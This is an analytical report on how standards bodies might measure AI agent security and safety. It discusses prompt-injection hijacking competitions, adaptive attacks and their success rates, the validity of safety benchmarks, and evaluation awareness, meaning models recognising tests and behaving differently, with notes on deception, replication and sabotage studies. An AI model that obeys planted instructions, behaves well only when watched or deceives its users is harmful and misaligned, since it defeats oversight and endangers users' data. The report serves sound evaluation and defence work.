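An early CAISI experiment shows how much the attack success rate depends on the attacker's preparation. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, describes tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model has since been superseded, but at the time it was among the best at resisting hijacking.

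CAISI used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. Each scenario pairs an ordinary user task with one the attacker has planted, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted task.

The strongest attack already in the framework succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks, and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three environments. The agent was the same throughout, so a certificate based on the 11% figure would have been accurate for known attacks but badly misleading about new ones.

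CAISI also looked at five attacker tasks that varied widely in seriousness, from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt at each task. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each, the average rose to 80%.

### Why 25 attempts gave only 80%

If an attack succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

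1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.57, the chance of at least one success is 98.5% after five attempts and within one in a billion of 100% after 25. CAISI's 80% is far lower because the attacks worked very often on some tasks and seldom on others. The table shows three invented patterns with the same average success rate on one attempt.

| Success rate for each of five tasks, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 25 attempts |
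|---|---|---|
| 57% on all five | 57% | 100% |
| 71% on four, 0% on one | 57% | 80% |
| 93% on three, 4% on one, 2% on one | 57% | 81% |

The middle and bottom rows both come close to CAISI's averages, but they describe different agents. In the middle row, one task is safe no matter how many times the attacker tries. In the bottom row, attacks on the two tasks that look nearly safe after one attempt succeed 64% and 40% of the time within 25 attempts. A drafter who sees only the averages can't tell which agent the laboratory tested.

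For a given average, the many-attempt rate is highest when every task is equally vulnerable, so a drafter who puts an average into the formula gets only an upper bound. The many-attempt rate can also rise while the one-attempt rate barely changes. When Chouldechova and colleagues changed the settings that control how varied a model's answers are, the one-attempt rate stayed near 20% at most settings. The rate over 49 attempts rose considerably, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. A limit on the one-attempt rate would have missed that increase.

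### The 2026 competition

The security company Gray Swan later tested agent hijacking in a public competition run with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI laboratories. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against each model. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

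The 41 scenarios covered agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In 32 of them, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final message to the user gave no sign of it. This definition is stricter than the one CAISI used in 2025. Judging from the paper's figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but met the other criteria in only about half of those. If a standard counted every harmful action, the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been nearly twice as high.

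The choice of denominator makes an even larger difference. Participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted 67,634 of their attempts. The same data therefore support all of these percentages:

| What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Successes per attempt, all models | 3.2% |
| Successes per judged submission, all models | 12.8% |
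| Successes per attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Scenarios in which somebody broke Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% (13 of 37) |
| Models that somebody broke | 100% (13 of 13) |

The 12.8% leaves out most of the attempts that participants could see had failed, while the 3.2% includes all their experiments. The 35% may be the most useful for a company choosing a model, because it shows how many kinds of job a determined crowd could turn against the user. (The 37 scenarios exclude four from a preliminary round.)

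An earlier competition shows a more extreme version of the same problem. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models, of which just over 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. They then built a benchmark from the data, and the success rate on it was close to 100% for every agent they tested. A drafter could cite either number as the vulnerability of leading agents in 2025.

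### What the competition did not measure

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, not as real-world attack frequencies. The participants had more information than most criminals would, because they could read the conversation that preceded the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked that the filters some companies place around their models be switched off, so a deployed product could resist attacks better than its model did here.

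But the bound applies more to the attackers' information than to their effort. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts and showed no sign of levelling off, so attackers would probably have broken more scenarios in a longer competition. They also had only one turn, so they couldn't build on the agent's reply within the same conversation. Attackers chose their own targets, so effort was uneven, although most models had between 130 and 160 attackers.

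The confidence intervals are also a problem. The paper reports a rate of 4.82% for agents that use tools, with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval this narrow appears to allow only for chance in a very large number of attempts. The attempts were not independent, since a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence and 63 of the successful attacks were nearly identical. With different participants, the rate could easily have fallen outside the interval.

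Each attack ran only once against its target. When the researchers reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks, many failed against the same model. The previous section described this variation between trials, which affects a security test more than a benchmark because one lucky run counts as a successful attack.

### What a low rate allows

The lowest attack success rate in the competition was 0.5%. An attacker can send 1,000 emails for almost nothing, and even at that rate, if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995^1,000, or about 99%.

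A test in which no attack succeeds only puts an upper limit on the true success rate. If the true rate is 1%, the same formula gives a laboratory about a 5% chance of seeing no success in 300 independent attempts, because 0.99^300 is 0.049. At the usual 95% confidence, such a result rules out rates above about 1% but not lower ones. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n attempts without a success is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts.

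The table applies this to a standard that requires zero successes in the test.

| True success rate | At least one success in 1,000 real attacks | System passes a 300-attempt test | System passes a 3,000-attempt test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 97% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 99% | 22% | Practically 0% |
| 1% | Over 99.9% | 5% | Practically 0% |

A supplier whose system has an attack success rate of 0.5% would pass the 300-attempt test more than one time in five. If the standard let the supplier take the test five times without changing the system, it would have a 72% chance of passing at least once. A system with a rate of 0.1% would fail one time in four. A test of 3,000 attempts would separate the two systems much better, but having skilled people make that many attempts on every product would be expensive.

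The main weakness of these calculations is that they assume attempts are independent. Sending a thousand copies of an email that the assistant reliably ignores is less likely to succeed than the formula predicts, while attackers who learn from each failure should do better than predicted. Most importantly, the figures apply only to attacks like the ones in the test.

### Why a fixed test set ages

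A fixed list of attacks is attractive to a standards body because any laboratory can run it and compare results. But developers can also read the list. If they train a model on the listed attacks, or test against them until the success rate falls, the list no longer represents what an attacker would try next.

Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested this on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used adaptive attacks, developed against each defence, and achieved success rates above 90% on most of them. Two defences that let through about 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For another, the figure rose from 2% to 96%. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure the judge hadn't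 misclassified them.

People were still better attackers than programs. On a selected set of scenarios, human participants collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, since more than 500 people took part. It still suggests that a standard relying only on automated attacks would miss attacks that people would find.

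Newer models resist known attacks much better. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), attacks from Gray Swan's competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But the paper's own attacks, which groups of AI agents wrote for the system under test, still worked on the most robust models. So within a year of the paper describing it, the competition's collection of attacks was nearly useless as a test of these models, even though they were still vulnerable to new attacks.

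*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on agents that browse the web. Most of the attacks came from real websites. The researchers first tried each attack unchanged, then had a program rewrite it in response to the agent's behaviour, making up to 64 attempts in all on each of 1,024 tasks. The middle column below, which is not from the paper, uses the formula above to give the highest success rate that could be expected from repeating the original attacks 64 times.

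| Model | Original attack, one attempt | Ceiling for 64 repetitions | Adapted attack, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 73% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 27% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 32% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 85% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 85% | 95.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 32% | 95.4% |

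The jump from a few percent to more than 90% may reflect the change in the number of attempts as well as adaptation. For GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, the adapted rate is far above the ceiling, so the rewriting must have helped a lot. For the other four models, these figures can't separate the effect of rewriting from that of repetition. The ceilings are also rough, because a rate of 0.5% here means five successes.

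The fixed attacks also ranked the models in the wrong order. A buyer who relied on them would have chosen Kimi K2 over Claude Sonnet 5, but against adapted attacks Kimi K2 did worst of the seven models and Claude Sonnet 5 did best.

The success rate also depends on which attacks are in a fixed list. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the competition on other models, the ones that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A laboratory that built its list from attacks on weak models could truthfully report a rate of 0% for a strong one.

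Testing a product against a fixed list of attacks is still useful, because most attacks on the open web are not written for one particular agent. But the result doesn't measure how well the product resists someone trying to break that product.

### Setting a budget for the attacker

A standard could fix the attacker's resources instead of the attacks. It might specify that three experienced testers who know the defences get 40 hours and 1,000 attempts per task. Laboratories rate safes similarly, by how many minutes a team with stated tools needs to break in. The European draft for high-risk systems has a heading for assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, where part of this specification would fit naturally.

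Nasr and colleagues would object to a small budget. They assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and argue that nobody should call a defence secure if a cluster of processors can defeat it in a day. They wanted to know whether the defences work at all, but a buyer may also want to know how much effort an attack takes, since a defence that turns a five-minute job into a week's work will deter many criminals.

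A budget fixes the amount of effort but not its quality, which is the harder problem. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* describes one open-source program for adaptive attacks as the only reproducible one, and reports that its success rate was very low even against older models. A laboratory that used this program could spend the whole budget and report a low success rate for a product that the paper's own attacks would break. Two laboratories with equal budgets but differently skilled testers will report different rates, and a supplier has an incentive to hire the one with the weaker testers. A partial remedy would be to require each team to first attack a reference system with known weaknesses. If a team couldn't break that system, a low rate from it would be little evidence that the product is secure.

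### Repeating the competition

Gray Swan and its partners plan to repeat the competition, ideally every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* supports this approach because security tests must keep changing as attackers do, and people find weaknesses in models that already resist the known fixed attacks.

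New attacks keep the test relevant but make it harder to compare one round with the next. If the overall rate falls from 3% to 2%, the models may have improved, the scenarios may have been harder for attackers, or the best participants may not have taken part. Including a few unchanged older models in every round would help show whether the newer ones had improved. If the rate for the older models also fell by a third, the newer models probably hadn't improved.

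Competitions are also impractical for ordinary certification. A contest with a $40,000 prize pool and 464 participants makes sense for 13 models that millions of people use. The provider of an applicant-ranking program can't expect to attract a crowd of participants for every release. The provider could rely on the result for the underlying model, but that result doesn't cover the provider's own instructions, permissions and filters.

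### Reporting tasks separately

An attack success rate averaged over tasks gives a harmless email and a ransom demand the same weight. In CAISI's 2025 experiments, the attacks seldom stole large amounts of data but often got the agent to run a malicious program. CAISI recommended looking at each task individually and not dismissing a rare success that would do great harm.

An average attack success rate can combine very different rates for different types of attack, as results for Claude Sonnet 5 show. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of attacks on compliance documents that models write, reports an average rate of 10.7% for this model. The rate was 45% for attacks that tried to make the model falsify something and 5% or lower for each of the other four types. In Chen and colleagues' test, adapted attacks against the same model succeeded on 40.6% of tasks when they only had to change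 the agent's answer, but on 7.9% when they had to make the agent take an action with lasting effects.

A drafter could therefore set a strict limit for payments and deletions and a looser one for a misleading summary. Somebody would have to decide which harms are serious, and the answer would differ between a bank and a news site, but that is easier to decide than what average rate is acceptable. Measuring each task separately makes the estimates less precise. If a laboratory spreads 300 attempts over ten tasks, each gets 30, and if none of the 30 succeeds, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

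### Ranking without a pass mark

A standards body could also require a common test, publish a ranking of the results, and let buyers decide what level is acceptable. It would then not have to justify a pass threshold. A ranking is also less sensitive to flaws in the test, because many of them affect all the systems tested. In the 2026 competition, the order of the models stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated. A buyer could not have inferred that order from the models' general ability, which had only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation with the attack success rate.

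The ranking of models is less stable between tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the most vulnerable model in the competition, but two other models did worse when the researchers reran the selected attacks. The web-browsing results above show a much larger reversal. A ranking is therefore good evidence only about the kind of attacker who took part.

A buyer also can't decide from a ranking whether to use any of the systems. The best model in the competition still failed in 13 of 37 scenarios. A certificate needs a cut-off, which a ranking doesn't supply. Requiring a product to rank among the top three would be strange, because it could lose its certificate when a competitor released a better product.

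### The international drafts on red teaming

ISO and IEC are working on two documents on the subject. One of them, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, is planned as a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects that are still developing. The project entered the work programme on 15 April 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a page from the Serbian standards institute (ISS). Its scope is guidance on planning, carrying out and reporting red teaming for all types of AI system. Guidance that has to suit both a chatbot and a camera on a production line is unlikely to contain an attack budget or a limit on the success rate.

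The project page for *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* at DIN, the German standards institute, lists the work under a joint group of SC 42, the AI subcommittee, and SC 7, the software engineering subcommittee. The joint group doesn't include SC 27, the security subcommittee. That fits the document's emphasis on test processes, but it is odd given that the method consists of attacking systems.

Singapore proposed the other document, ISO/IEC 42119-8. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) says that it would standardise how to test generative AI, focusing on benchmarking and red teaming. MLex's *Singapore proposes global standard for generative-AI testing* (2026) lists reproducible and comparable results among the proposed standard's aims. ISO says it contains requirements as well as guidance, along with methods for analysing and interpreting results.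 The international network of AI institutes left such methods out of its own document on benchmarks. ISO/IEC 42119-8 covers systems that take text and return text, so an assistant that also sends and deletes email may fall partly outside it.

The Singaporean document builds on ISO/IEC 42119-7, so delays to one could hold up the other. Both could be useful without setting a pass mark. If they required every published rate to be reported with the attacker's knowledge, the number of attempts, the tasks, the judge's error rates and the denominator, readers could at least tell whether rates of 2% and 40% measured the same thing.

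## Do AI safety tests measure safety?

Most AI safety tests measure how a model answers a set of prompts. Few test designers have checked how closely those answers correspond to the harm a system causes in use, and current models can distinguish tests from real use better than chance. A good result is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe, though a bad result can still be useful evidence that something is wrong.

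Attack success rates measure security, since they are based on what an attacker achieves. Safety is the absence of harm, with or without an attacker. The email assistant fails at both security and safety if hidden instructions make it forward a contract to a thief, but only at safety if it sends the contract to the wrong customer without anybody tricking it.

A security tester can define success by the attacker's goal and check a log to see whether the contract left the mailbox. The tendency to deceive is much harder to measure. Suppose the assistant tells its user that it has sent an invitation when it hasn't. The mail program may have returned a false confirmation, or the model may have produced the sentence that usually comes next. Or training may have rewarded reports of success, so that the model reports success even when its own records show a failure. The user reads the same sentence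 in all three cases, but only the last is close to what people mean by deception.

Loss of control is another property that people define differently. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a definition that policymakers could use and found that the existing ones might cover different outcomes. Definitions from defence, aviation and nuclear power didn't settle the matter either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Nobody can predict every answer today's chatbots give, so anyone drafting a standard with this definition would have to decide how much unpredictability counts as loss of control.

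### What 210 safety benchmarks have in common

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and coded each one for the risks it covers, how it quantifies them, and how it connects those numbers to the real world. Their definition of safety includes any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so the 210 include jailbreak tests, which are security tests in the narrower sense.

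| What the benchmark does | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses fixed, predefined test data | 186 | 89% |
| Looks only for known risks with preset triggers | 170 | 81% |
| Reports mainly or only a pass/fail proportion | 166 | 79% |
| Tests single, isolated exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| Grounds its definitions or proxies in an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard | 79 | 38% |
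| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 | 7% |

The 38% matters most to a standards body. A designer's own definition of toxicity may be a good one, but nobody can compare the resulting score with one based on a different private definition. Grounding a definition in a regulation doesn't make the test valid, though, because a designer can quote the regulation accurately and still write poor questions about it.

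Yu and colleagues describe the typical safety score as a proxy of a proxy. A designer starts with an abstract property, such as whether a chatbot harms people in distress. She writes prompts to represent that property, then reduces the answers to a number, such as the share the chatbot refuses. Each step can lose part of what she wanted to measure. If a toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, users don't necessarily experience half as much harm, because nobody has worked out how much harm a given difference in the score represents in actual use.

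One repair they suggest is to weight each result by how often people make that kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model refuses 98% of requests for bomb-making instructions and 90% of requests for insults. If one query in 100,000 asks about bombs and one in 1,000 asks for insults, the model answers a bomb request once in 5 million queries and an insult request once in 10,000. These frequencies differ by a factor of 500, even though the refusal rates are similar. The formula is still a proxy, because it counts every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful and leaves out severity, and most people would worry more about the bombs.

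Yu and colleagues applied their recommendations to a benchmark about the mental health of American teenagers. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave answers below the "good" threshold 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because the calculation put its platform's share of use at 59%, compared with 3% for Claude. This estimate is useful to a public health agency deciding where to look first, but it wouldn't work as a product requirement, because a supplier could fail for having many users. The underlying scores are also rough, since the language model that graded the answers was compared with an expert on just 30 sampled items and agreed exactly on 77% of them.

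### Whether the judges agree

Agents add more steps between the property and the score. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 of them report no measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance. The usual correction has the form:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters label answers at random, and each picks "safe" 95% of the time. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the answers without reading any of them. If a paper reports 91% agreement between raters who pick "safe" at that rate, κ is 0.005 / 0.095, or about 0.05, which is barely better than chance. Safety tests are particularly prone to this problem because raters label most answers "safe".

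The correction can change the results a lot. In a preprint that Caban cites, a program that graded answers by matching text had a κ of 0.049 with human annotators. The best language model judge reached 0.567, while the humans reached 0.835 with each other. Caban picked the 55 papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so 26 out of 55 isn't an estimate for the whole field.

Even with good judging, a test is unreliable if its tasks are flawed. Caban cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks, including a set of airline booking tasks where agents that did nothing passed 38% of the time. Simulated customers are another source of error. In another study, swapping the language model that played the customer changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

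Caban combines these problems in a formula, in which total validity is at most the product of the validity of the tasks, the simulation and the judging. If a test loses 30%, 20% and 25% at the three stages, at most 42% of its validity remains. Caban presents the formula as a heuristic, and it shouldn't be treated as more than that. The three factors are different kinds of statistic (one minus a distance between distributions, a correlation coefficient and an agreement coefficient), so it isn't clear what their product is a percentage of. Caban also couldn't quantify the judging stage for any of the five benchmark configurations he examined. His survey of papers supports his case better than the formula does.

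### The study of 194,955 questions

Caban repeats the claim that questions on evading human oversight, self-replication and autonomous AI development are absent from the "entire public benchmark corpus". Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) made this claim in *Bench-2-CoP* after analysing 194,955 questions from only six benchmarks. MMLU, a collection of exam questions, supplies 59% of the total, and BBQ, a test of social bias, supplies another 30%.

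Prandi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort every question into the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It assigned no questions to the three capabilities above. Sorting errors probably don't explain this. In a sample of 597 questions labelled by experts, the model found 76% of the capability labels. If its misses were independent, the chance of it missing all of five relevant questions would be less than one in a thousand. But 76% is an average over all the capabilities, and the sample can't have contained many questions about self-replication, so nobody knows how well the model identifies those. The result is still plausible, because multiple-choice exam questions are unlikely to test whether a model can copy itself to another server.

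The choice of benchmarks is a bigger problem. Prandi and colleagues started from the tests that five large developers report, then dropped those about coding and mathematics. That removed SWE-bench, a set of software engineering tasks that is closer to AI development than any test they kept. The six benchmarks they kept also exclude SecureBio's biosecurity tests, even though their own list shows OpenAI and Anthropic using them. They then found only 17 questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

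The study's high coverage figures should be read as cautiously as its zeros. The study counted many of MMLU's factual questions as tests of hallucination, on the grounds that a wrong answer is a false statement. It then counted hallucination towards the risk of "harmful manipulation". That risk reached 88% coverage as a result, even though a model's answers to chemistry questions, for example, are little evidence of whether it manipulates people.

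Prandi and colleagues conclude that current public benchmarks are not enough on their own to demonstrate compliance. They specify that they are not claiming other safety benchmarks are missing, and they note that developers also commission specialised tests, often confidential ones. A developer who offered only these six scores would have almost no evidence about loss of control, but the study doesn't show what a developer with better tests could demonstrate.

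Such tests exist, but they have problems of their own. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties linked to loss of control, including strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the right property, covered all of it, and would generalise to real use. No study did well on generalising to real use.

Strategic deception had the most evidence, with seven assessments, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the models were matching patterns in an artificial prompt rather than pursuing a goal. The two studies of autonomous replication had opposing results. Ratings for situational awareness ranged from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible", depending on how strictly the raters scored. These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not probabilities. The evidence covers models available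 up to mid-2025.

The difficulty of testing dangerous properties realistically is a better argument against treating test results as proof of compliance than the missing questions are. Developers can write new questions, but a fully realistic test of self-replication would mean letting a model try to spread outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues suggest that responsible researchers may never be able to get strong evidence of this kind for the most dangerous properties.

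### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. A language model can learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. If a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, the result no longer describes its behaviour in use. Researchers call this problem evaluation awareness, though some use the term only for the recognition, not the change in behaviour.

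*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. Each model read 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and answered questions such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The paper reports the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The 12 models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model did best.

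In 2025, Needham and colleagues reported that nine models achieved an AUROC of up to 0.83 at recognising evaluations, and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. That year Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned evaluations in up to a third of runs in one set of tests. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed such awareness rose from 20% to 80% over its training.

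Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether each conversation was a test, so their results don't show that models make this judgment unprompted. They treat the results as an upper limit on what a model would notice on its own. The models also produced false positives. In a side experiment with transcripts based on real coding sessions, the average "this is a test" score was between 0.41 and 0.60, depending on which company's model had written the replies.

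Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less clear. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, found that a system with a memory module was more likely to recognise a test than one without, and scored higher on safety. That fits the Volkswagen pattern, though memory could also have raised the score in other ways. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence from experiments that adjusted the internal activations linked to test awareness. Safety behaviour changed significantly, but the effect differed between models. A test can overstate safety if a model behaves well because it is being tested, or understate it if the model behaves badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

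*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises the later evidence, which is mixed. In one study, adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Reading a model's reasoning is also not a reliable way to check whether it recognises a test. According to *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, most of the open-weight models it surveyed almost never mentioned being tested. Whether they recognised a test depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the setting looked.

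*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model often mentioned being tested, which made the results unreliable. Declining was probably right, but a certification laboratory in the same position would have no way to record an inconclusive result on a certificate. Security tests could be unreliable for the same reason, since an agent that recognises a fake inbox might resist planted instructions that it would follow in a real one.

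A laboratory testing a model's safety can at least also measure whether the model can tell the test from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute did both with four models, which it placed in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research.

### ARIA and its measurement trees

NIST has tried to use fewer proxies by observing people as they use AI systems. Its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) ran a pilot with three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips. NIST tested each application with scripted prompts, red teamers who tried to break its rules, and ordinary users. Seven annotators labelled 508 of the resulting conversations, and the testers filled in questionnaires (NIST, 2025, AI 700-2).

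NIST combines these data in a measurement tree. Individual answers sit at the bottom, and each level above summarises the one below it, up to a single score from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. Anyone who doubts the score can follow it back down to the answers. The pilot published these examples:

| Type of test | Trip planner | TV series | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
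| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary users | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **Overall** | **2.88** | **4.29** | **6.30** |

In every column, the overall score equals the highest of the three scores above it. One level down, the meal planner's 2.80 is the average of 3.56 from annotators and 2.03 from users. The choice of rules affects the result. If the overall score were an average instead of the highest value, the meal planner would score about 4.2 rather than 6.3. Its 6.3 also comes entirely from a script of eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs, while ordinary users found much less wrong. The best thing about the method is that its tree is open, so readers can see all this.

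The pilot is not close to being a test with a pass mark. NIST warns that the columns can't be compared, because each has a different application and task. *Branching Out* (2025), a paper on measurement trees, does not rank the models because the pilot scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty. NIST also matched the questions to the property only after testing, and wants to do so at the design stage in future.

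Even here, NIST relied on proxies, using spoilers to stand in for private, proprietary or dangerous information. An application might protect the ending of a television series well and a customer's address badly, or the reverse. Annotators also had difficulty judging whether an application had broken its rules. Before calibration, they recorded 185 cases of "yes", 445 of "no" and 111 of "unable to determine". Those rules concerned spoilers, recipes and travel directions, and deception would presumably be harder to judge.

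### TEVV-Athlon and the Singapore Consensus

The TEVV-Athlon draft of August 2026 takes the customised approach further. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) According to NIST, an organisation builds its assessment from "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks", each of which relates to a concept the organisation wants to measure. The seller of the email assistant might choose misdirected mail as a block, a week of supervised office work as the event, and a program that compares recipients with the user's instructions as the tool. The seller then has to state what a test is for before running it, which many benchmark designers don't do.

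The vocabulary of AI testing isn't settled yet. NIST asked commenters whether it had defined and used the terms "testing", "evaluation", "verification" and "validation" properly. Laboratories are unlikely to produce comparable results while these definitions are still open to comment.

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a 2025 research agenda from an international conference, treats metrology, the science of measurement, as part of assessing AI risk. It calls for precise, repeatable measurements and ways for third parties to check them. These goals are sensible, but the agenda supplies no test method. Precision also would not solve the proxy problem, because a laboratory can measure a refusal rate to three decimal places without learning how much harm the refusals prevent.

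### What an imperfect test is still good for

The tests can still be useful, because an imperfect test can change a decision if the people using it know roughly how it fails. Caban also says that agent evaluation isn't worthless.

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous tendency. The test catches 60% of models that have it and wrongly fails 5% of those that don't. The table shows what the buyer should believe afterwards, and what happens if half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognise it and behave well. (The numbers are invented.)

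| | Chance of the tendency after a pass | Chance after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Test catches 60% | 10% | 75% |
| Test catches 30%, because of recognition | 16% | 60% |

In the second row, a pass barely changes the buyer's 20% estimate, but a failure still triples it. A buyer could reasonably refuse a model that fails but give little credit to one that passes. A certificate, however, is awarded for passing, the less informative result.

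Nobody knows the 60% or the 5%, but researchers can estimate them with model organisms, which are models trained on purpose to have a particular property, such as a hidden objective. A laboratory could run its test on a set of these and a set of ordinary models, and count how many the test classifies correctly. The estimate would probably overstate the test's accuracy, because a tendency trained in deliberately may be easier to find than one that emerged by accident.

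Prandi and colleagues recommend that regulators combine benchmark scores with red teaming, monitoring of systems in use and formal methods. Li and colleagues want developers to publish how recognisable each safety test is alongside its result. All of this depends on designers admitting what their tests miss, but designers did so explicitly for only 72 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed.

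## What can be specified for AI agents?

Standards bodies can already write precise requirements limiting what an AI agent can access, because ordinary software enforces those limits. They have no agreed test for whether an agent keeps to its task when its permissions allow it to do more.

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. Suppose two companies use the same email assistant, built on the same model. The first company lets it read mail and draft replies. The second also lets it send mail, open the contracts folder and browse the web. If the model follows a hidden instruction from an attacker, the first company gets a strange draft, while the second may have a contract leaked. A test of the model alone would give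 both companies the same attack success rate.

The second company has also added data sources, and a stranger can now plant instructions on any web page the assistant reads. If the assistant logs in with an employee's account, the company's records won't show whether the employee or the assistant sent the contract.

In its reply to the request, the think tank CNAS (2026) pointed out that traditional software follows predefined instructions, while agents interpret what they read and choose their own actions. A company therefore has to trust an agent's judgment as well as its code, and CNAS found no mature framework for doing that.

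### What CAISI asked

CAISI published its request for information on 8 January 2026. It contains 24 questions in five groups, and CAISI marked nine of them as priorities for anyone short of time.

| Group | Questions | Priorities | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 5 | 2 | How do threats to agents differ from threats to other software? |
| Security practices | 5 | 2 | Which controls on the model, the surrounding system and human oversight work, and how mature are they? |
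| Assessment | 4 | 2 | How could somebody assess the security of a particular agent? |
| Deployment environments | 5 | 3 | How can an operator limit what an agent reaches, undo its actions and monitor it? |
| Other considerations | 5 | 0 | Where should research concentrate, and what are other countries doing? |

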